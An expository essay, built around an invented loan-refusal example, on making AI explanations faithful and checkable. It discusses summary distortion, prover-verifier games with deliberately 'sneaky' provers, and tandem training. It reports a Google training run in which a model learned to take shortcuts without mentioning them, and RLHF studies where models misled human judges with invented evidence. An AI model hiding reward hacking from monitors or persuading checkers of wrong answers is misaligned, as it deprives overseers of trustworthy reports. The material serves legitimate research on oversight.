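> The applicant has an income value of 3.0, 2 years of employment and 1 missed payment. The score is 10 × 3.0 + 2 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 26, which is below 40, so the output is "refuse". The missed payment comes from bank data and hasn't been confirmed with the applicant, but without it the score would be 34 and the output would be the same. The rate of wrong refusals is unknown because there is no repayment data for people without a loan. A loan officer can override the output.

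The auditor's version is for someone who has to judge the lender's conduct:

> The lender refused this application because it scored 26 and approval requires 40. Income contributed 30 points, time in the job 4 and one missed payment −8. The lender took the missed payment from the bank's record and did not confirm it with the applicant. The missed payment did not change the outcome, since the score without it would be 34. The lender cannot say how many refused applicants would have repaid, because it has repayment records only for people who got a loan. Loan officers can make exceptions. Age is not an input, but each year in the job adds 2 points.

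The auditor will also want the scores and decisions for all applicants, because one case can't show a pattern. The applicant's letter, written for a general reader, is more than twice as long as the loan officer's note. Plain language often takes more words because the writer has to supply what a specialist would fill in herself.

Suppose a manager finds the letter too long and replaces its reasons with one sentence: "We refused your loan because of a missed payment." That sentence is false. The missed payment is the only input that took points away, but entry 5 shows that the applicant would have been refused without it. She would conclude that the missed payment was all that kept her from getting the loan. She might spend weeks getting the bank to correct its record, then apply again and be refused a second time. Meanwhile, the auditor would read that the missed payment made no difference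 to the outcome.

"A missed payment lowered your score, but we would have refused the loan even without it" is true and only a little longer. The lender still has to decide how much emphasis to give the missed payment relative to the applicant's income and time in the job, since these are competing reasons for the refusal.

### Checking the shorter versions

A checker has to test each version against the record in two ways. First, every sentence in the version must follow from the record, which the manager's sentence does not. Second, the version must include every entry it was supposed to keep. "You scored 26 and needed 40" passes the first test because it is true, but fails the second because it gives no reasons.

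Researchers often report only whether versions of a text contradict each other. *SciZoom* (2026), which tests how well models summarise scientific papers at several lengths, reports that contradictions between the lengths made up at most 0.4 per cent of the results for any model, and that in more than 89 per cent one version followed from another. This is encouraging, but a summary can agree with its source and still leave out the most important point.

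*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google that checks for both omissions and additions. A model splits the original text into separate claims and looks for each one in the simplified text, then lists anything in the simplified text that has no counterpart in the original. Each error adds to a total: 4 points for an invented falsehood or a claim that has become false, 2 for a missing claim, and 1 for a claim that has become less specific. The researchers chose these weights by judgement. A lender could use the same procedure but should penalise an omission only if that version had to include the missing entry, because the loan officer's note leaves out some details on purpose.

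A model should not be the only checker. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research papers into policy briefs, found that leading models accepted too many claims merely because they sounded plausible. A person should therefore look closely at words such as "because", "only" and "always", which can turn a true statement into a false one. The lender can also test a plausible claim such as "We refused your loan because of a missed payment" by running the formula again without the missed payment. If the result stays the same, as it does here, the sentence needs rewriting.

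Drawing each version directly from the full record is safer than shortening one version to make the next. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose building explanations in three stages, starting with the algorithm and knowledge of the field, then adding users' input, and then having a language model write for non-experts. The order makes sense, but errors can accumulate if each stage relies on the one before. If each rewriting kept 95 per cent of the claims accurate, independently of earlier errors, only about 86 per cent would still be accurate after three rewritings.

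Readers should also be able to trace a short version back to the record. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility of replacing phrases such as "the proof is left to the reader" with a request to a language model, which would supply the missing steps in one form for people and another that a computer can check. The lender could more simply link each sentence of the letter to its numbered entry in the record. An applicant who doubted the figure of 34 could then see how the lender calculated it.

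### What simplified texts gain

Guidroz and colleagues also tested whether machine simplification helps people understand a text. They selected 31 passages from biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and technology news, and had Google's Gemini model rewrite them in simpler language. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to see the original, the simplified text or both. Each passage had two multiple-choice questions with five options each, and only some participants could look back at the text while answering.

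Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original answered 44.3 per cent of questions correctly and those with the simplified version 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for biomedical papers (14.6 points) than for finance (5.5), technology (3.8) or law (3.5). People who could not look back did worse with either text, but simplification still raised their scores by about 4 points.

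Simplification also raised people's confidence by 0.24 on a five-point scale and made the questions seem easier, even in some subjects where accuracy hardly changed. A lender that asked applicants only whether a new letter was clearer could therefore get better ratings even if applicants understood it no better than the old one.

The study can't show how simplification affects specialists, because the researchers excluded people with a background in the subject of their assigned text. The participants were also paid survey-takers with no personal stake in the texts. Someone who has just received a diagnosis or a refusal may read more carefully, and could gain either more or less from simplification than they did.

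The questions also did not reveal some errors. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring and emphysema. The simplified text changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", but doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. It also changed a lack of specific treatments to "limited treatment options". Neither change affected the answer to the question, so readers could score better while learning something that was not in the original.

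### What summaries lose

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines whether models distort research by drawing broader conclusions than the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce heart attacks"), used the present tense, or recommended an action.

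One example concerns the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original study found that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking certain other treatments or none. The output from Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

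The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did. In the "accuracy" prompt, the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Summaries from the first three models contained broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy made these models worse, and across all the abstract summaries it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. A model's "temperature" controls how random its wording is, and setting it to zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds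 of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 machine summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in the expert ones. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

These figures measure departures from the original, which aren't always errors. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted as a broader conclusion, though many readers would see no difference, and some findings do justify a general statement. The models tested are now old, but most of the newer ones did worse than the older ones, so a lender can't assume that current models no longer have the problem.

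A follow-up experiment suggests that wording does matter, and that its effect differs between readers. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) had 192 people without a graduate degree and 240 with one rate one-sentence research findings. Each finding was in an unqualified form ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense or with a word such as "might". Laypeople judged the unqualified sentences to be more credible, and to apply to more people, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings still. A specialist and a general reader can therefore form different beliefs even when their versions contain the same sentence.

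News coverage of the earlier study also lost some detail. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries and did not include Llama. The article also treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when it says "five times more likely", although Peters and Chin-Yee use nearly the same phrase in their abstract. If 40 per cent of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would put the machine summaries at 76 per cent, less than twice the experts' share.

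A lender can avoid most of this by writing about the specific case, in the past tense and with its numbers. "One missed payment took away 8 points" is hard to read as a broader claim. A loan officer might read "Missed payments lead to refusal" as a rough tendency, but an applicant could read it as a rule. An applicant with one missed payment can still score 48, and believing that rule could stop her from applying for a loan she would get.

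## Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A lender whose chatbot answers thousands of applicants doesn't have enough staff time to compare every reply with the record. Developers can make the comparison easier by training the model to write answers in which a less capable reader can find the mistakes. One method is the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and other researchers proposed in 2021 and Kirchner and colleagues adapted for language models. One model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The verifier stands in for human readers because training needs far more judgements than people could easily supply.

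### Completeness and soundness

The two halves of checkability have technical names. If v is the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, then:

- Completeness means that for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v = 1.
- Soundness means that for every problem and every prover of the same kind, v = 0 whenever the solution is wrong.

Soundness is hard to achieve because it must hold for every prover. A verifier may catch a model's ordinary slips and still accept an error from a model trained to disguise errors. But soundness covers only provers of the same kind, so a verifier that is safe with one model may fail with a stronger one. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often the prover is right, how often the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and how often the verifier accepts wrong ones.

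Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, the two conditions hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, a prover rewarded for fooling it would switch to that solution, and the verifier would do worse. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution. Real language models can't, so the theorem is a reason to try the training but doesn't guarantee it will work.

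### Two solutions in one round

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem, then train the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The prover is one model with two prompts. In the helpful role, it has to explain the right answer. In the sneaky role, it has to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not point it out. After each round, the researchers reset both models to their starting state and add the newly trained prover's solutions to the verifier's training set. The problems are school mathematics, and the two models never train on the same problem.

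One correct solution answers a problem about the total weight of five animals and their 20-pound container. A pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each. The frog weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The solution works out that the snake weighs 60 pounds and the bird 30, and reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. It also includes the phrase "the pink frog is a green toad", which is odd English but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

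In a sneaky solution from a later round, Tom and Jerry share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and charges each of them $100. The division should give 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each. Every step after the division follows correctly, so a reader who checked only whether the steps made sense would accept the answer.

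To calculate the rewards, the researchers take a batch of solutions that the prover wrote for one problem while playing one role, and subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. The scores below are invented.

| Role | Solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 260 pounds, clearly set out | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Helpful | 260 pounds, hard to follow | −0.3 | −1 |
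| Helpful | 240 pounds, forgetting the container | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sneaky | $100 each, with the division error | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sneaky | $100 each, with an obvious error | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sneaky | $75 each, which is correct | +0.7 | −0.7 |

A solution with an above-average score earns that score if its answer suits the role and loses that amount if not. Every other solution earns −1, even a correct one from the helpful prover. The helpful prover therefore earns less for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow than for a convincing wrong one. This violates the theorem's condition that every answer that suits the role must earn more than every answer that doesn't.

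Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the prover the verifier's score if its answer suited the role and a fixed penalty if not. This worked less well, probably because the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a very small model could also distinguish the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

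The verifier's next training set includes more solutions like the one about the paint, so it gets better at catching errors of that kind. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and the flaws became smaller. An early sneaky answer to a question about unsold lemonade speculated about why the seller had gone into business, but by the third round the flaw could be a single mistaken division.

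### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to judge. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours and did not find out how well they had done. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

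Some of the solutions came from a model trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, the model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The decline was worst for problems the model often got wrong, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

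With the prover-verifier game, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of problems and the model trained only for correctness about 80 per cent, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

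A loss of accuracy that large can cancel out much of what the reader gains. Suppose (these percentages are invented) that she accepts 90 per cent of the right answers from either model, 60 per cent of the wrong answers from the more accurate model, and 20 per cent of the wrong answers from the more checkable one. Out of 100 answers, the more accurate model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so her false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 14 per cent. The more checkable model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. She accepts 54 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so her false trust is 13 per cent. It barely falls because the more checkable model makes twice as many errors, which offsets most of her improvement in spotting them.

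Some of the difficulty may have come from length alone, because nobody can read a long solution in the 45 seconds allowed. An auditor with an hour might have coped, so the result applies better to someone short of time, such as a loan officer with a queue of cases.

The evidence that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions is weaker, because the main test did not include those solutions. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because the participants may have learned or grown tired. Tiredness could explain the decline, but learning can't easily explain it, since practice should have made them more accurate. It is plausible but not well established that a prover trained to fool a small verifier also gets better at fooling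 people.

### Choosing a verifier and finding true answers

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too much weaker. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote filler. One problem said that Aliya is 3, that Shawna is three times as old and that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover repeatedly introduced "useful concepts" and concluded that the father paid 385 dollars, when the correct answer was that he is 45.

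When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they accept that better training settings might have helped at both extremes of verifier size.

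The method also needs problems with known answers, since the reward depends on whether the prover is right. The lender has many such problems. For example, it can use the formula to work out whether correcting the missed payment would get the applicant a loan. It can then reward its chatbot for a "no" that a small model can confirm from 26 + 8 = 34. In the sneaky role, the chatbot might learn to write, "Ask the bank to correct its record, and your application will succeed." But the lender can't train the chatbot this way to explain whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the lender doesn't know. The question of whether two points per year in a job is fair also has no known correct answer to train on.

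Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one kind of problem, with short and fairly standard solutions. They also note that some judgements are hard to support in words. For example, people easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how they know whose it is.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

The legibility tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same written steps that the reader uses to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution for readers, and Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver only for correctness. They then kept it fixed and trained a translator to turn its output into a proof that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator wrote convincing proofs of wrong answers, and had access to the true answer so that it could avoid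 it.

This required a new definition of completeness. In the original game, the prover had to solve every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the proof whenever the answer is right, so a model can make mistakes and still be checkable.

The solver got 57.0 per cent of 1,024 school mathematics test problems right, and the figure after translation was 56.9 per cent. A single prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game got 22.3 per cent right. That makes the tax look much larger than in the original experiment, but the set-up may explain some of the difference. Kim and Lee note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

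The researchers did not test the translations on people. They observed that the texts generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which would probably help a reader with 45 seconds, but mistakes can still be hard to spot in a short proof. The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, and more than four in ten of the solver's answers were wrong. During training, the translator earned a positive reward for a convincing proof only if the solver's answer was right. A reader who uses the finished system doesn't know which answers are right and still has to check them.

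Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, and 99.8 per cent of the translations did. This standard is much weaker than requiring a translation to report how the solver reached the answer. If the lender used a translator for its refusals, the manager's false sentence, "We refused your loan because of a missed payment", would pass, since it keeps the word "refused". A translator for decisions would also have to keep the reasons for them.

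### Taking turns with a weaker model

A reader who can finish a half-written solution shows that she understands it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. A stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write each solution together, with one of them chosen at random to write each word. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again, while the junior stays unchanged. When the senior writes in a way the junior can't continue, the answer will often be wrong, so training favors writing that the junior can continue. Nobody has to define "clear writing" or tell the senior what the junior doesn't know.

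In the main experiment, the senior had learned from worked examples that repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation that the junior did not use. The share of the senior's solutions containing the notation fell from 99 per cent before tandem training to zero after 20 updates. The senior's accuracy fell from 39 to 33 per cent, and the junior's was 24 per cent. When the junior worked in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, the senior switched to that language within 80 updates.

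The simple training method probably caused most of the fall in accuracy, so the fall may not be a legibility tax. West and colleagues trained another copy of the senior in the same way but without a junior, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 40 to 34 per cent. This copy kept using the notation, so the junior's presence explains the change in notation. A revised method that also learned from failed solutions greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

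No people took part in these experiments. The brackets are more a convenient sign of adaptation than a real obstacle, since most people could read a solution that contained them. The senior also adapts only to its partner, so switching to Bulgarian makes it easier for a Bulgarian-speaking junior to follow but much harder for most loan officers in Dublin.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a newer model and a standard modern training procedure. The senior and the junior began as copies of the same model, and only the senior went on learning. Alone, it came to solve problems about as well as a model trained without a partner. The researchers then paired each of these two models with the junior, alternating reasoning steps, and counted how many problems each pair solved at least once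 in four attempts. When working with the junior, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score and the other kept 94.3 per cent.

Jiao and colleagues switched writers between words during training because a model that was replaced only at the end of a sentence could keep writing by never finishing one. They also measured legibility by how well the junior could predict the senior's next piece of text. The average prediction error fell from 0.129 to 0.118 but did not change for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

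These measures also used the junior model in place of human readers. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior, for example if the senior corrects the junior's mistakes or the junior works out its part on its own. Prediction has a similar weakness, because a common mistake may be easier to predict than an unusual correct step. Tandem training rewards text that a weaker model can continue, while the prover-verifier game also trains the checker to reject incorrect solutions.

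### Measuring how much a trace helps

Roytburg and colleagues studied the traces of existing models rather than training models to be legible. They tested how well weaker models could finish a problem from the opening part of a trace, which they call transfer utility. A trace's score is the weaker model's average success over many cut-off points. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of an American law school admissions test.

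A trace could score well just by revealing the answer early, so the researchers repeated the ranking using only the part of each trace before the answer first appeared. The order of the models stayed similar (average rank correlation 0.84).

Their conclusion that the best-performing models wrote some of the least useful traces fits the two most accurate models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which ranked 11th and 9th of 12 for usefulness. But the next two most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third. The OpenAI models' low ranks may have more to do with how OpenAI trains its models than with accuracy.

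Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether small models could tell right traces from wrong ones. For competition mathematics, they inserted errors into traces and asked a small model to flag the faulty ones. The higher a writer's transfer utility, the more of these flags were correct (correlation 0.90). For science questions, they found no link after controlling for trace length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a calculation from the text but can't recheck a scientific fact it doesn't know. Similarly, an applicant can recheck the sum in her letter, but not the claim that people with missed payments repay less often.

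The reward models that developers often use to score outputs during training do not seem to encourage useful traces. Among correct traces, the scores from three such models were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

This study did not test people either, and people may well respond differently from small models. Longer traces tended to help the small models more (correlation 0.68). But Kirchner and colleagues' contractors did badly with long solutions, though these had other faults too. A trace may also change how much a lay reader trusts the answer, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing people.

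### When training penalises the reasoning itself

All these methods reward a model for text that a weaker reader can use. A developer who wants honest reasoning might instead penalise bad statements in the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning.

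A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Suppose the lender trains a model to write scoring software and rewards any program that passes ten tests. The model could write a program that returns the ten expected results without calculating anything. Its trace might include "I'll just return the expected values", which would alert anyone who read it. If training penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by writing a program that calculates the scores, or by taking the same shortcut and leaving the sentence out.

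*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones among them rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the traces for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

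The run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

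Penalising reasoning and rewarding checkable answers differ in whether the model gains by leaving something out. Under Google's accidental penalty, a model that stopped mentioning a shortcut did better. In the prover-verifier game, a helpful prover that leaves out a necessary step is likely to do worse, because the verifier can't confirm the answer. It also can't do well with a convincing wrong answer, because the developer knows the true one. This protection depends on the quality of the answer key. If the lender had only the ten tests, a program that contained the ten expected results would count as correct in the game too.

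The original game only partly avoids this danger. The prover's solution was also its reasoning, so training put pressure on the reasoning, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. This is another reason, besides accuracy, to use a separate translator. The verifier then scores only the text written for the reader, which leaves the solver's reasoning free of that pressure. Tandem training shapes the reasoning directly. It doesn't reward a model for not mentioning shortcuts, but West and colleagues acknowledge that it could make traces more persuasive where that is undesirable.

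Leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback, because training for correct answers can make it unreadable and doesn't penalize this. Jiao and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses its own algebraic shorthand to plan moves in a set of puzzle games. A trace like that may hide nothing and still be useless to a person checking for shortcuts. Developers therefore have to weigh the risk of a trace that becomes hard to read against the risk of one that reads well but omits what matters.

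The lender can train its chatbot's replies to applicants to be easy to check, using questions whose answers can be calculated from the formula. It can keep the reasoning traces for staff who investigate complaints, without rewarding or penalising their wording. It should also inspect the scoring software directly, since a trace with no sign of a shortcut doesn't show that the model took none. It needs to test the replies on applicants before relying on them, because the prover-verifier game is the only one of these training methods that has been tested on people, and those people were judging school mathematics.

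## Guarding against explanations shaped by the explainer's interests

Training can make a chatbot's replies easy to check, but the lender still decides what they mention and may not want applicants to understand everything. An applicant who fully understood why she was refused a loan could accuse the lender of discrimination, pass its formula to a competitor or overstate her income next time. Other people who explain the refusal also have interests, and they, like the lender, can serve them without writing anything false.

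### True sentences that serve an interest

The invented applicant earns €3,000 a month, has been in her job for two years and has one missed payment on record. She scored 26 and needed 40. Each sentence below is true, or at least defensible.

| Who explains | Wants | Might write | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Approval | "You took off 8 points for a payment I never missed." | With those points she would still have been 6 short |
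| Lender | No discrimination claim | "Low income was the main reason." | Time in the job also counted |
| Developer | More lenders using the program | "Every applicant gets the same formula and a list of reasons." | Nobody knows how many refused applicants would have repaid |
| Auditor | Evidence of fault | "Thirteen more years in a job add 26 points." | Someone new to a job who earns €4,000 can still get a loan |

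The lender's sentence depends on whom it compares her with. The next table breaks down the gap between her score and the score of each of two people the lender approved.

| Approved applicant | Income | Time in the job | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000, three years, none missed (46 points) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| €3,200, nine years, none missed (50 points) | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The applicant's income is the main reason in the first comparison, and her short time in the job is the main reason in the second. A lender that expects complaints from young workers can use the first comparison to explain its decision.

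The lender can also shape the explanation through its wording and level of detail. "A missed payment" sounds settled, but an applicant who reads "a payment that your bank recorded as missed" may think to check the record. An auditor is less likely to think of young people when reading "employment history" than when reading "years in your current job". The lender could also make the years easy to miss by mentioning them only once, on page 30 of a long document.

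Developers have a commercial reason to make explanations reassuring. The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed thought ease of understanding helped determine whether a tool was adopted, because it affected whether people trusted the tool and could defend using it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a cruder way to shape explanations, in which software automatically discards any that reveal the use of information banned from credit scoring, such as gender in many countries.

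American law limits which reasons a lender can give for refusing credit, but still leaves the lender some choice. The lender must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must be factors it actually used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, and that the rules don't prescribe a single method for choosing reasons. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on notices about decisions by complex algorithms, but lenders must still send accurate notices.

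A method can also hide a useful reason unintentionally. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed dividing the gap between a refused applicant and an approved profile among the factors, then naming the largest. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, but if that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

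### The argument that the producer can always choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of explaining a complex model after it has made a decision. They call a setting adversarial if the person explaining and the reader have opposing interests, and cooperative if they want the same thing. Their argument has four steps:

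1. An explanation helps an applicant contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method of explanation measures a different property of the model, and none of these is the real reason.
3. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the model and often the data with which the method compares the applicant. Any of these can change the explanation.
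4. A lender that expects a challenge will prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, and an outsider can't prove it wrong, because it is as defensible as the alternatives.

Their experiments mainly support the second and third steps. In a German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations per person. On diabetes data, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions but could give different feature attributions for a patient even when their predictions matched. On breast cancer data, the attributions from a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. A provider can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide what the model relies on.

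Bordt and colleagues don't think an outside examiner solves the problem. To check that an explanation matches the model, she has to be able to submit cases to the model, and then she can ignore the explanation and test the model directly. For example, if she submits the refused applicant's details with nine years in the job instead of two, she will see the score rise by 14 points.

### Where the argument is weaker

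Many explanations may fit a decision, but others don't, so the lender can't truthfully blame a second missed payment. A counterfactual explanation, unlike a feature attribution, is also a prediction that the applicant can test. If the lender tells her that €4,400 a month would have been enough, then refuses her at €4,400 when nothing else has got worse, she has found either an error or a change in the formula.

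Explanations may also save an examiner work. In *XAudit*, Yadav (2022) found counterfactuals extremely helpful to an auditor checking whether a model is sensitive to a particular input. With the lender's formula, for example, if "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance, the nearest approved case differs from the applicant's in proportion to the weights, so one counterfactual reveals how heavily each input counts relative to the others. But this works only if the lender reports the nearest case, which the auditor can't assume in an adversarial setting.

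Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to models that people can read directly, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. The invented lender's formula is a simple sum, but the lender could still mislead applicants by choosing a convenient comparison. Anyone with the formula could discover this.

They also exempt cooperative settings such as debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medicine. An engineer looking for a fault in her own program gains nothing from a flattering explanation. Medicine is less clear because a company that sells a diagnostic tool wants doctors to diagnose correctly but also wants them to buy the tool.

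The lender and the applicant share some interests too. The lender could lose a good customer over an error in her bank's record, so it has a reason to tell her where the missed payment came from. It has less reason to discuss how the formula treats young workers. The lender can therefore be candid about one input and evasive about another in the same letter.

Legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examined explanations of automated bank decisions and raised no concern that the bank's interests might conflict with the customer's, although they generally thought the explanations did not let people exercise their rights effectively. But a reader who sees only the finished explanation can't tell what else the bank could have written, and so could easily miss a biased selection.

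### When training rewards a model for being believed

Training can lead a language model to favour convincing answers over correct ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Training can therefore reward a wrong answer when the raters don't notice the mistake.

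In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who judge a model's answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how people judged programs.

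The table shows how many wrong answers people accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after the models were trained, but the models were barely more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. On the programming task, their faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

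*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen and colleagues replied that human judges often have limited information too.

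The reviewers then repeated the reading task with a newer model, general chatbot ratings and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the test with human judges or retrain models for the other two rows of the table. They still accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

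The original judges did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect. It is more relevant to a lender that trains its chatbot on applicants' ratings. Applicants can't see the lender's records, just as the reward model had no access to the passage, so they may give comforting mistakes high ratings. Staff who can see the records should rate the replies instead.

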